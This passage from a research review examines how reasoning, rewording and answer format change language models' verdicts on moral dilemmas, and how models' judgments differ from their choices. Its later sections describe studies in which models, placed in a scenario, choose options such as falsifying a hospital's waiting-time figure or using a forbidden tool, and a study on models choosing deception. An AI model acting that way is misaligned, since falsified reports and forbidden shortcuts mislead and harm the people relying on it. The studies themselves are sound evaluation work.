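Rewording the situation changed the verdict in 6 of 100 comparisons across the ten reworded pairs, counting each model under each setting separately. Switching reasoning on changed 25 of 499 verdicts. On these figures, reasoning changed verdicts about as often as rewording did, though ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

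### Agreement between models

Madur also tested whether reasoning makes different models agree more, using Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement and corrects for chance. The formula is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here the share of pairs of models that give different verdicts on the same scenario. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were assigned to the scenarios at random. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and chance-level agreement gives about 0. For example, if half of all verdicts are "permissible", Dₑ is about 0.5, and models that disagree in 10% of pairs have an alpha of about 0.8.

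Over all the scenarios, reasoning made no detectable difference to alpha, which was 0.781 with reasoning off (95% interval 0.696 to 0.864) and 0.789 with it on (0.695 to 0.872).

Madur then looked separately at the 21 scenarios on which at least one model had dissented with reasoning off. They include the footbridge case, where only Gemini approved of pushing the stranger, and the loop case, where Claude and GPT-5.5 rejected the action and the other three models accepted it. Alpha on these scenarios rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with reasoning on, but the 95% interval for the change (−0.05 to 0.36) includes zero. A second test, comparing the number of agreeing pairs on each scenario, gave p = 0.026, but Madur notes that this would not be significant after correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons in the study.

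The starting alpha of 0.08 is less alarming than Madur's description of it as near chance suggests. The five models form ten pairs, and a single dissenter makes four of them disagree. Since every scenario in the set has a dissenter, the observed disagreement, Dₒ, must be at least 0.4, and alpha can't be higher than about 0.2 however well the models agree in general. The average scenario had 5.4 agreeing pairs out of ten. If every model had a clear majority verdict, then four of the five models agreed on 15 scenarios, and the models split three to two on only 6.

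The same selection makes a rise in agreement likely even if reasoning does nothing. Madur picked the disputed scenarios because the models disagreed on them with reasoning off, so none could be unanimous in that condition. With reasoning on, a model that had differed by chance could give the same answer as the others. Chance should also lower agreement on the 79 scenarios where all five models had agreed, and agreement did fall there, with one model differing from the rest on four of them. Across both groups, the share of agreeing pairs rose only from about 90% to 91%. Choosing the disputed scenarios from one batch of replies and measuring agreement on a new batch would remove this problem.

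Madur wrote all 100 scenarios alone, and no panel of ethicists checked them. The agreement figures therefore depend on one person's mix of easy and contested cases. This doesn't invalidate them, because agreement between models can be measured without knowing the right answers. Many of the scenarios are also classics that almost certainly appeared in the models' training data.

### Framework labels and personal background

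DeepSeek labelled itself utilitarian in 43% of replies with reasoning off and 48% with it on, and deontological in 46% and 47%. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 used both labels more often (utilitarian rose from 30% to 34%, deontological from 41% to 43%) and the less common labels less often. The other three models' labels hardly changed. Madur treats these shifts as suggestive only, because each model's interval for the change includes zero.

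Madur is more confident in the finding that labels changed more often than verdicts in all five models, and infers that reasoning changes the rationale's label more often than the verdict. But labels also varied more than verdicts when the setting stayed the same. Across a model's three replies under one setting, the label varied on 4 to 22 scenarios, and nearly all of the differences between settings fall within that range. Random changes are also more likely with six labels to choose from than with two verdicts. And the label is only the model's own description of its reasons, chosen from a list.

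Reasoning appeared to make judgments less dependent on a person's background. With reasoning off, DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts in three of the ten triplets, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen in two each. With reasoning on, each was inconsistent in only one, as were Claude and Gemini in both settings. The improvement totals four triplets, and consistency isn't always desirable. In one triplet, DeepSeek excused shoplifting by an unemployed parent whose children had not eaten for two days and by a parent whose pay was late, but not by a well-off professional, a distinction most moral theories would also draw.

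### Other tests of more and less reasoning

Some larger comparisons combine this design with others. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, found reasoning models more decisive on 27 trolley variants, but only some of the pairs they compared were the same model with reasoning on and off. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, found reasoning models closer to human preferences in driverless-car dilemmas, especially among small models. Takemoto also pooled models whose reasoning was switched on and off with separately trained ones. The measure covers nine attributes, so a model can move closer to human preferences without saving more lives.

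Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*. They wrote 285 prompts in which a person or animal is at little risk while an object is about to be damaged. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in, and the model must say which it would deal with first. A rule that puts living beings before property conflicts with preventing the greater damage, though nobody has to be sacrificed. The table shows how often each model dealt with the person or animal first.

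| Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 18% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 17% | 5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 44% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% | 28% |
| dots3-note-prev | 32% | 18% |

Seven of the eight models moved toward preventing the greater damage, some by far more than the few points Madur found. Switching reasoning on or off can therefore have a small or large effect, depending on the scenarios.

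The effect did not grow steadily with reasoning effort. Most of the fall in GPT-5.6 Sol came between no reasoning and low effort, and MiniMax's low setting was slightly worse than no reasoning. Effort settings are also a poor measure of how much a model reasons. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the settings changed the length of reasoning only modestly, and barely at all on arithmetic.

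Testing how reasoning length affects a model's answers requires setting the length, rather than comparing the long and short chains of thought the model happens to write. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of bias in numerical estimates, longer reasoning usually went with less bias. But the models reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side they disfavoured, so the first answer influenced the length.

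*Think Before You Lie* had ordinary chat models reason for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences about whether to be honest when honesty would leave them worse off. The models chose honesty more often after reasoning, and generally more often the longer they reasoned. Changing Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning effort between low, medium and high made almost no difference.

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave seven models, with reasoning on and off, a dilemma in which two patients need the same kidney and one has damaged their own health, for instance by heavy drinking. Most people would give the kidney to the other patient, but the models usually allocated it at random. With reasoning on, most model families held the patient who had damaged their health more responsible for the illness, but if anything they became more likely to allocate the kidney at random.

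In all three studies, reasoning mostly strengthened the answer that models already gave more often. Models were already honest about 80% of the time before they reasoned, for example. *Think Before You Lie* found that rewording the question, sampling again or adding noise to a model's activations reversed deceptive answers much more easily than honest ones. It suggests that reasoning strengthens the more common answer because it also moves the model toward whichever answer is more stable. If the same is true of sacrificial dilemmas, reasoning would make a model more utilitarian only where its stable answer was already utilitarian.

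One of Li and colleagues' results doesn't fit this pattern, because reasoning overturned the more common answer. They chose eight scenes in which models often put the person or animal first, and asked about the risk to each side before asking for a decision. When Qwen3.5-27B correctly said that the object was at greater risk, it still chose the person or animal 23% of the time with reasoning off and 58% with it on. When the researchers cut its chains of thought short on the same scenes, the rate fell from 66% to between 28% and 38%.

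The content of the longer text may explain this. Li and colleagues inserted a single sentence into partly written chains of thought from four models. Compared with a neutral sentence, one giving living beings priority over property made the models 19 to 38 percentage points more likely to choose the person or animal. A reminder of the physical risks moved them toward the object by at most about five points.

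## Rewording and reordering the question

In Madur's tests, rewording a scenario changed verdicts about as often as turning on reasoning did. A new verdict may be reasonable if the new wording brings out different features of the situation. But some changes affect only how the model has to answer, such as which letter labels an option, which answer comes first, or whether "yes" means approving or opposing. A verdict that depends on such details is poor evidence of a moral outlook, and a comparison of two models or two training stages may mostly measure the effects of these details.

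### Labels that reverse a preference

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reran Takemoto's driverless-car experiment on the smaller Llama 2 chat model. With his prompt, they reproduced his results almost exactly. When they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" and left the 50,000 scenarios unchanged, nearly all of the model's preferences reversed.

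With the new labels, the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. When the researchers went back to the old labels but put Case 2 first, the model strongly favoured Case 1, whatever that case contained.

The model appeared to have preferences even though it ignored what the options contained. According to Oh and Demberg, this happened because Takemoto's scenarios spread the attributes unevenly between the two labels. For example, if option (B) spares the larger group in 60% of scenarios, a model that always answers (B) will save the larger group 60% of the time and seem to prefer saving more people. A model that always answers (A) will save the larger group only 40% of the time and seem to prefer smaller groups.

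With balanced scenarios, some models chose at random on several attributes, and small changes to the prompt shifted the preferences of every model tested. The researchers conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". That conclusion is fair for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, but less convincing for the strongest preferences of larger models. GPT-4 scored above 0.9 for saving the larger group, and a habit of picking one label could produce that score only if the scenarios were extremely unbalanced.

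### Three things in one "yes"

Yes/no questions have the same problem, though less obviously. A model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve? Answer yes or no" has endorsed the action, used the word "yes" and picked the answer that came first. Cheung and colleagues measured yes–no bias by reversing the question, but Huang points out that one reversal can't show which of these explains the answer. A model that answers "no" both when asked whether it approves and when asked whether it opposes may favour the word "no" or whichever answer comes second. Huang calls such influences response-form bias.

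The remedy is to change the verb and the order of the answers separately, which gives four versions of each question. The table shows a hypothetical model that starts with a 50% chance of saying "yes". Its moral stance adds 20 percentage points to whichever answer endorses the action. A bias against the word "yes" lowers the chance of that answer by 10 points, and a bias against the first-listed answer moves 15 points from the first answer to the second.

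| Question | Order of answers | Chance of "yes" | Chance of endorsing the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | yes or no | 45% | 45% |
| Do you approve? | no or yes | 75% | 75% |
| Do you oppose? | yes or no | 5% | 95% |
| Do you oppose? | no or yes | 35% | 65% |

We can calculate all three influences from the averages. The model endorses the action 70% of the time, so its stance moves the rate 20 points above an even split. It says "yes" 40% of the time, so the word itself moves the rate 10 points below an even split. It says "yes" 25% of the time when "yes" comes first and 55% when it comes second, so position moves the rate 15 points either side of the 40% average.

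A researcher who reversed the question but always wrote "yes or no" would see only the rows with 45% and 5%. Their average is 25%, which would look like a 25-point bias against the word "yes", although 15 of those points come from position. The researcher would still measure the model's stance correctly, because the endorsement rates in those two rows, 45% and 95%, also average 70%.

Huang reports these biases on a scale from −1 to +1. On that scale, a single reversal gives the chance of "yes" minus the chance of "no", which can be called the flip contrast. For the invented model, the flip contrast is −0.5, the sum of −0.2 for the word and −0.3 for position.

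### Letters in place of words

The four versions still don't separate the influence of the word "yes" from the influence of giving an affirmative answer. A model could tend to affirm whatever it is asked, whichever word or symbol it has to use. It would then approve of an action when asked whether it approves and oppose the same action when asked whether it opposes. Huang calls this tendency verdict attachment.

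To measure it, Huang replaced the answer words with letters. In some prompts "A" meant yes and "B" meant no, and in others the meanings were swapped. Varying the letters' meanings, the verb and the order gives eight versions, in which each letter means "yes" half the time and comes first half the time. If a model still picks the letter for "yes" more often than the letter for "no", neither the letter itself nor its position can be the reason.

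The study covers ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 reasoning configurations, with a total of 1.35 million trials. Its 20 dilemmas come from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Several models refused to answer the two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18.

### Stance, susceptibility and decisiveness

Averages like these depend on which dilemmas a researcher picks. When a model strongly favours one option, it gives the same verdict however the question is put, so a test of only easy cases would find almost no bias in any model. Huang therefore also measured each model's stance without a yes/no question, by having it rate how acceptable each option was on scales such as 0 to 10. The average over 24 versions of this request gives a stance θ between −1 and +1, where a positive value favours the cost–benefit option.

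The fitted model connects this stance to the verdicts:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

For the effect of the answer word, p₊ is the chance of choosing the cost–benefit option when "yes" stands for it, p₋ is the chance when "no" does, and σ is the logistic function. Framing susceptibility, m, is how much the form of the answer shifts the stance. The parameter s measures decisiveness and is smaller for more decisive models. Huang fits the effect of position separately in the same way.

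On an evenly balanced dilemma (θ = 0), a model with m = −0.2 and s = 0.2 chooses the cost–benefit option 27% of the time when "yes" stands for that option and 73% when "no" does, a gap of 46 points. On a clear dilemma (θ = 0.8), the rates are 95% and 99%, so the gap is only 4 points even though the model's susceptibility is the same.

Huang found that a flip contrast near zero had different explanations in different models. GPT-5.4-mini with no reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so any susceptibility to the answer word should have been visible, but its m was only −0.03 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.09). Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and in the fit its small contrast results from a large pull toward "no" and an opposing pull toward the first answer. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive (s = 0.03) that its susceptibility was hard to estimate.

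Huang tested the fitted model on ten new dilemmas with Claude Haiku 4.5, fixing the predictions before looking at the yes/no answers. The predicted average effect of the answer word was −0.44, and the observed effect was −0.49. For position, the figures were −0.37 and −0.32. But the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and reusing the old average would have predicted the position effect better. The formula helps explain why a bias can disappear in an average, but it can't yet reliably predict a model's answer to a particular dilemma.

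### Where the biases come from

The largest flip contrasts came almost entirely from word and position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off had a contrast of −0.91, meaning it answered "no" about 95% of the time, averaged over the questions about approving and opposing. The word accounted for −0.70 and position for −0.21. Haiku 4.5 had a contrast of −0.74, of which the word accounted for −0.40.

Several newer models showed the opposite pattern, with small flip contrasts but a strong lean toward the affirmative when they answered with letters. The table gives both figures for two OpenAI models.

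| Model | Reasoning effort | Flip contrast | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | none | −0.08 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | low | −0.07 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | high | −0.09 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | none | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | low | +0.19 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | high | +0.11 | +0.12 |

Luna's verdict attachment of +0.42 means that it picked the affirmative letter 71% of the time, even though affirming meant approving in half the questions and opposing in the other half. The results were similar when numerals or plus and minus signs replaced the letters. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, which Huang describes as "genuinely robust", was robust to the words "yes" and "no" but leaned toward affirming by 0.22 with both letters and numerals.

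The +0.42 figure depends on wording. Huang's main test reverses a question by changing one word, from "approve" to "oppose". In a follow-up, Huang rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, so that one version was about taking the action and the other about the alternative. Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, and the interval for the lower figure includes zero. But the rewritten questions increased the bias toward "no" in Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Because a model's yes–no bias varies with wording, researchers can't correct its scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

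### What post-training may have distorted

Cheung and colleagues attributed yes–no bias to chatbot training because the chat version of Llama 3.1 had it and the base version didn't. Huang tested no base models, so Huang's results don't contradict that comparison, but they make it less clear what the comparison shows. Training may have changed how the model turns its judgment into an answer without changing the judgment itself.

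With thinking off, Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to almost every question, but its acceptability ratings ranged from −0.95 on one dilemma to +0.67 on another. The yes/no answers therefore hide most of the variation between dilemmas that appears in the ratings.

Someone who asks a chatbot a yes/no question can still get the opposite advice after rewording it, whether the cause is a word, a position or a tendency to affirm. The practical warning in Cheung and colleagues' study therefore still applies.

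Their finding of omission bias is also largely unaffected, because they averaged over both wordings of each question. This cancels a preference for "no", just as the rows with 45% and 95% averaged to the right stance. Averaging does not fully cancel the preference in a model as extreme as Sonnet 4.5. If a model says "no" nearly every time, averaging pulls its verdicts toward 50% on every dilemma, so the method would probably understate its omission bias.

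Researchers could also use the fitted model to test whether post-training only magnified a slight bias that the base model already had. They could read ratings and yes/no answers from the token probabilities of Llama 3.1's base and chat versions, then fit s and m separately for each version. If post-training only magnified the bias, s would be lower in the chat version and m would be about the same.

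### What reasoning changed

The models often produced no reasoning when asked for it. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of trials, Sonnet 4.6 in 96.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 60.5%. With a budget of 8,000 thinking tokens, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven. A study that found no difference between these settings and no reasoning would mostly have compared answers written with little or no reasoning in both conditions.

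When models reasoned at length, the large surface biases shrank. The flip contrast moved toward zero by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum effort nearly removed the effect of position (from −0.13 to −0.02) but did not detectably change the effect of the answer word.

More reasoning didn't always reduce bias. GPT-5.4-mini's flip contrast was almost zero without reasoning, largest at low effort, and smaller at high effort. In Luna, the contrast hardly changed but the verdict attachment fell by half, so measuring only the contrast would have missed the improvement.

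Huang's supplementary tables also provide evidence on whether reasoning makes models more utilitarian, with the response-form biases balanced out. The table below compares five models at their lowest and highest levels of reasoning. The share of cost–benefit verdicts comes from the eight versions with letters, and the average rating is the mean of θ over the 18 dilemmas. Both are calculated from Huang's figures.

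| Model | Cost–benefit verdicts | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36% to 54% | −0.11 to +0.08 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 53% to 65% | +0.13 to +0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% to 54% | +0.04 to +0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53% to 67% | +0.04 to +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% to 56% | +0.07 to +0.04 |

All five models gave more cost–benefit verdicts when they reasoned more, but apparently for different reasons. The three OpenAI models' ratings also moved toward the cost–benefit option, so their stance itself seems to have shifted. Opus 5's verdicts moved by 14 points, but its ratings did not change. It already rated the cost–benefit option as better in 13 of the 18 dilemmas, and a more decisive model would turn those mild leanings into firm verdicts. This matches Himmelreich's view that reasoning made OpenAI's models more decisive on the switch case rather than more utilitarian, though here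 the pattern appears in a Claude model.

Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did not consistently move toward cost–benefit verdicts. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, since there were only 18 dilemmas. Huang also collected the maximum-effort data for Sonnet 4.6 about two weeks after the rest.

The evidence that reasoning increases decisiveness is stronger for two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. With reasoning on, s fell from 0.27 to 0.15 in Qwen and from 0.30 to 0.13 in Nemotron. Greater decisiveness can also offset a gain in robustness. In Haiku 4.5, reasoning reduced m for the answer word by 59%, but s also fell, so m/s went from −1.11 to −1.21. The bias was therefore no smaller on an evenly balanced dilemma, where only m/s matters.

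Reasoning at high effort doesn't lead to a single moral outlook either. On their high settings, Gemini 3 Flash chose the cost–benefit option in about 91% of its letter answers and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in about 53%. Huang read some of Gemini 3 Flash's replies to check that it hadn't misread the rating scale, and the explanations did weigh outcomes much as a utilitarian would.

Refusals followed no simple pattern. With thinking off or at low effort, Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 requests to rate the vet dilemmas. It refused none with the 8,000-token budget, though it rarely used much of that budget. At maximum effort, it gave no usable ratings on those dilemmas. Researchers who compared only two of these settings could have concluded that reasoning removes refusals or that it makes no difference.

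### Moving the instructions

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* compares the effects of changing the answer format and changing the story. It uses 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four chat models had to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or say they needed more information. The table shows how often verdicts changed, averaged over the models.

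| Change | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same prompt again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial edit to the story | 7.5% |
| A remark that favours or blames the narrator | 10.8% |
| Retelling the story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

Developers put standing instructions in a separate message called the system prompt. Moving the same instructions there changed verdicts as often as asking the model to explain itself before deciding. In GPT-4.1, the move changed more verdicts (39%) than explaining first did (21%). So if a model answers differently after reasoning, the difference is hard to interpret until researchers know how much an irrelevant change to the prompt would have changed its answers.

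The paper also tested four reasoning models. Verdicts changed 17.2% of the time for o3-mini, 18.3% for Claude with extended thinking, 18.7% for DeepSeek R1 and 22.9% for QwQ-32B. The paper concludes that deliberation doesn't remove the dependence on format. These figures support that conclusion, but reasoning may still have made some difference. The overall rate of 19.4% is somewhat below the 22% to 28% for pairs of structured formats in the chat models, and most of the reasoning models had no matched chat model in the study. The paper also breaks down the reasoning models' rates by edits to the story, so it isn't clear how much of the 19.4% comes from format alone.

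Nearly half of the reasoning models' changed verdicts did not reverse the advice. A verdict might move from sole blame to shared blame, for instance, which still puts the narrator at fault.

Researchers can average over question formats to keep the choice of format from determining a result. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, averaged over three formats and both orders of the options, and found that enabling reasoning made only marginal differences.

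### Answers in the model's own words

Researchers can also drop the fixed answer choices. Huang asked models to state in their own words the one course of action they would take, and told them not to reply with yes, no or a letter. Other models, from two different families, then read each reply and recorded the chosen option.

The models rarely avoided the question. Judges from both families found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies and never assigned the same reply to opposite options. The choices correlated with the acceptability ratings, with a median of 0.87 across dilemmas, and the yes/no answers did so just as well once Huang had averaged out the effects of word and position. Three quite different methods therefore ranked the dilemmas similarly, which is good evidence that the models have a fairly stable stance even though their yes/no answers are unstable.

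Two methods can correlate highly and still disagree on some verdicts, since a model could choose the cost–benefit option more often under one method but rank the dilemmas in the same order. The judges were also less reliable at identifying whether a reply made a choice. Huang checked 120 difficult cases by hand, and the two judges' assessments matched Huang's in only 88% and 78% of them.

The method's success also depends on requiring the model to decide. Huang's prompts included sentences such as "You must decide." When the models in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* received only the story, 21% of their replies contained no verdict, and the share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38% to 9%. Some of that fall may come from the classifier used to sort the replies, which matched each human rater's five-way label only about half the time. Even so, a model may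 not give a user who just describes a quarrel the same verdict it gives when told to decide.

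## Judging an action and choosing it

A model may judge an act wrong when the story is about somebody else, but then choose that act when the prompt puts the model in the story. Studies that collect only judgments would miss this gap between judgment and behaviour. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap widens sharply once models work as autonomous agents.

Orion Reblitz-Richardson's *Principled Under Pressure* measured the gap between judging an action and choosing it by giving a model each scenario in two separate requests. In one, the model judged which of three options was right for the person in the story. In the other, the model was told that it was that person and had to choose. The study compared the model's choice with its own judgment, so it measured whether the model contradicted itself, not whether its answers were right.

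### A report on waiting times

In one scenario, Dana has to report a hospital's average emergency-room wait to the state health board, which pays a bonus if the average is under thirty minutes. This quarter the average was thirty-eight, and staff had filled in two weeks of missing data by hand. The bonus funds three jobs in Dana's office, including her own, and nobody outside the office has seen the raw logs. She can report thirty-eight minutes with a note about the missing data, adjust the data and report twenty-nine, or ask for an extension. The study labels these options norm-consistent, violating and neutral, respectively.

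A second version keeps the same options but removes the temptation. The board only files the report, the director mentions a new tracking system instead of anyone's job, and the board can ask for the logs at any time. If a model still falsifies the figure more often when acting as Dana than it recommends falsifying it when advising Dana, the bonus can't be the reason.

The 248 scenarios, each with a pressure-free version, cover five kinds of pressure:

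- 56 in which breaking a norm gets a task done, as in Dana's case.
- 56 in which a forbidden tool offers a shortcut.
- 40 in which loyalty to a group conflicts with fair treatment.
- 56 in which the advantageous option harms someone who isn't present, such as a farmer whose cattle would lose their water.
- 40 in which someone objects to the model's answer and it must decide whether to give in.

Language models from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the scenarios, so the temptations are limited to those the models generated. Most of the scenarios set a norm against an advantage rather than one moral theory against another. Utilitarians and deontologists would both normally tell Dana to report thirty-eight minutes, so a model that falsifies the figure has not become more utilitarian.

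### One in five

The model gave its judgment after reasoning but made its choice immediately. A scenario counts as a gap if the model has a stable judgment against the violating option but picks that option in most of 32 attempts, with the options shuffled. A judgment is stable if it is the model's most probable one and also the majority among eight sampled judgments. For example, there is a gap if the model's stable judgment is that Dana should report thirty-eight minutes, but it reports twenty-nine in 20 of its 32 attempts.

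The main analysis kept only scenarios in which the judgment was stable and OLMo 3 7B Instruct chose the violating option at least sometimes. Outside the group about giving in to objections, 74 of the 208 original scenarios passed. Another 74 failed because the judgment was unstable, 38 because the model rarely or never violated the norm, and 22 because it violated the norm and judged that to be right. Adding variants of the original scenarios brought the total that passed to 136.

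OLMo 3 showed a gap between judgment and choice in 19% of the screened scenarios with a clear result (95% interval 11% to 28%). The screening removed scenarios that didn't tempt the model, so this rate doesn't estimate how often it contradicts itself in general. With the pressure removed, the rate was 10%. In the 100 scenarios where both versions gave a clear result, pressure added 10 percentage points (interval 0 to 19), so its effect by this measure may be close to zero.

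The probabilities that the model gave each option provide a more sensitive measure. The table shows the average probability of the violating option.

| Version | When choosing | When judging | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pressure | 44% | 26% | 18 points |
| Pressure removed | 28% | 16% | 12 points |

Pressure added 5.4 points to the difference before rounding (2.1 to 8.6). The other 12 points appeared with nothing at stake, so "one in five" overstates the effect of temptation on this model. Those 12 points probably arose in large part because the model reasoned before judging but not before choosing.

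Unreliable judgments could also create an apparent gap. Rewording the request changed OLMo 3's judgment in 30% of scenarios. But in the 67 scenarios where four wordings all produced the same judgment, the effect of pressure was larger than before, at 7.9 points (2.9 to 12.8). If unreliable judgments had caused the gap, the effect should have been smaller in these scenarios.

### The same weights with different post-training

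To compare models, the study had each one answer with a letter at once both when judging and when choosing, so reasoning no longer separated the two. It used an enlarged set of 586 scenarios, not screened by any model's behaviour. The quantity of interest is

E = (p_choose − p_judge) with pressure − (p_choose − p_judge) without pressure,

where p is the probability of the violating option. Suppose a model gives "report twenty-nine" a 40% chance as Dana and 20% when judging Dana, but 25% and 15% when there is no bonus. Then E is 20 − 10, or 10 points.

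| Model | Company or institute behind the post-training | E in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Ai2 | 1.8 (0.8 to 2.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat model | Meta | 2.8 (2.0 to 3.6) |
| Tülu 3 8B | Ai2 | 0.1 (−0.7 to 1.0) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.8 (−2.3 to 0.9) |
| GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning | OpenAI | −0.1 (−1.1 to 0.8) |

As a check, each model received a system prompt with an order to take the violating option. This moved every model's choices by 50 points or more, so an insensitive test doesn't explain the near-zero results.

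The comparison between Llama and Tülu 3 is the most informative. Ai2 made Tülu 3 8B from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, so the two started from identical weights. Differences in size, architecture or pretraining text therefore can't explain why Meta's version had a gap and Ai2's did not. Their E values differed by 2.7 points (1.7 to 3.7) on the same scenarios, and by much more on the scenarios that were most tempting for each model. Corrected for the effect of selecting those scenarios, Llama's gap on them was 14.3 points and Tülu 3's was −0.4.

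The comparison is strong evidence that post-training can determine whether a model acts on its judgment, at least for models of this size. It doesn't show which difference in post-training is responsible, because the two recipes differ in data, methods and chat format. Tülu 3 already had no detectable gap after SFT, so the cause probably lies in that stage or in what Meta did differently. The comparison also doesn't show whether Meta's training created a gap or Ai2's removed one, because a base model can't take the same test in chat format.

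### SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in OLMo 3

OLMo 3 already had a gap of 1.5 points after SFT (0.7 to 2.3). DPO barely changed the gap, by −0.1 points (−0.6 to 0.5), and reinforcement learning added 0.4 (0.04 to 0.78). That increase may only mean that training magnified existing leanings, since it was no longer detectable after adjusting for how decisive each checkpoint was.

DPO did change how the model behaved when nothing was at stake. It raised the probability of the violating option when the model was choosing an action, relative to when it was judging one, by 1.1 points (0.7 to 1.6). In Tülu 3, the increase was 1.7 points. Samway and colleagues found that DPO also made a larger Tülu 3 model save more people in driverless-car dilemmas. Neither study shows which preference pairs were responsible.

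The base model's results are harder to interpret. It showed a gap of 1.7 points when the study presented the scenarios as plain text for it to continue, which suggests that pretraining may already have produced some of OLMo 3's gap. But the plain-text format seriously distorted the results of the finished chat model. With nothing at stake, OLMo 3 Instruct in its normal chat format favoured the violating option 5.5 points more when choosing than when judging, but in plain text it favoured that option 3.8 points less when choosing. Comparing it with its base model in plain text could therefore easily suggest, wrongly, that post-training had made the model more cautious when it acts. The distortion appeared in both Ai2 models but not in Meta's chat model.

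### Thinking about the stakes

In another test, OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 wrote up to 512 tokens before choosing. In one condition, they reasoned about what was at stake. In the other, which controlled for the length of the text, they restated the situation in detail without evaluating it. The table shows changes in the probability of the violating option, in percentage points, on the scenarios that had tempted each model.

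| | OLMo 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in which the reasoning finished | 8% | 90% |
| Reasoning compared with restating | −7.7 | −35.0 |
| Reasoning compared with a restatement cut short | −11.2 | −32.0 |
| Reasoning compared with restating, pressure removed | −5.2 | −20.8 |

Both models moved toward their own judgment. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared, because OLMo 3 nearly always had to answer in the middle of its reasoning. Cutting the text short doesn't explain OLMo 3's result, since cutting the restatement short made the violating option *more* likely. But the result may not hold for finished reasoning. When OLMo 3 had 2,048 tokens for each of 16 scenarios, its decision changed in four, not always in the same direction.

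Reasoning also made the violating option less likely when there was no pressure. In OLMo 3, the option's probability after reasoning was 72% of its probability after restating when there was pressure, and 73% when there was none. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 30% and 32%. Since the proportional reduction was about the same in both versions, there is little sign that reasoning specifically counteracts temptation. In OLMo 3, adding a sentence to the restatement to name the relevant norm produced about a third of the reduction without any reasoning.

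*Think Before You Lie* provides independent support, because OLMo 3 7B was among the models that more often chose honesty despite its downsides after reasoning. The researchers doubt that the arguments in the reasoning fully explain this change. They gave another model samples of the reasoning, cut off before the decision, and asked it to predict what the decision would be. It predicted correctly for 97% of the samples that ended in honesty but only 53% of those that ended in deception, which they describe as no better than chance.

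The reasoning contained a good deal of information about the decision, more than that description suggests. The predictor predicted deception for 53% of the deceptive samples, missing nearly half, but for only 3% of the honest ones. Half the samples ended in deception, so it was right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

However, *Principled Under Pressure* cites a 2026 study by Rakshit and colleagues in which reasoning before acting did not by itself bring models' actions into line with their stated values. That study used value profiles and free-text actions and had no restatement task for comparison, so the two results may not conflict.

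### When the rule does harm

Reporting the true waiting time both follows the rule and avoids harm, as does the norm-consistent option in nearly all the other scenarios. A model that reasons its way to that option could therefore be responding to the rule or to the harm. To separate the two, Reblitz-Richardson added 264 scenarios in which a written rule requires approval before someone acts, but waiting for approval would let an absent person suffer a loss. The model can follow the rule, break it openly to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which also follows the rule but happens too late to prevent the loss. The table shows how reasoning changed the probability of each option, in percentage points, compared with restating the situation.

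| Option | OLMo 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Break the rule and prevent the loss | −7.6 | −5.0 |
| Follow the rule | +12.3 | −2.2 |
| Contact the approver | −4.7 | +7.1 |

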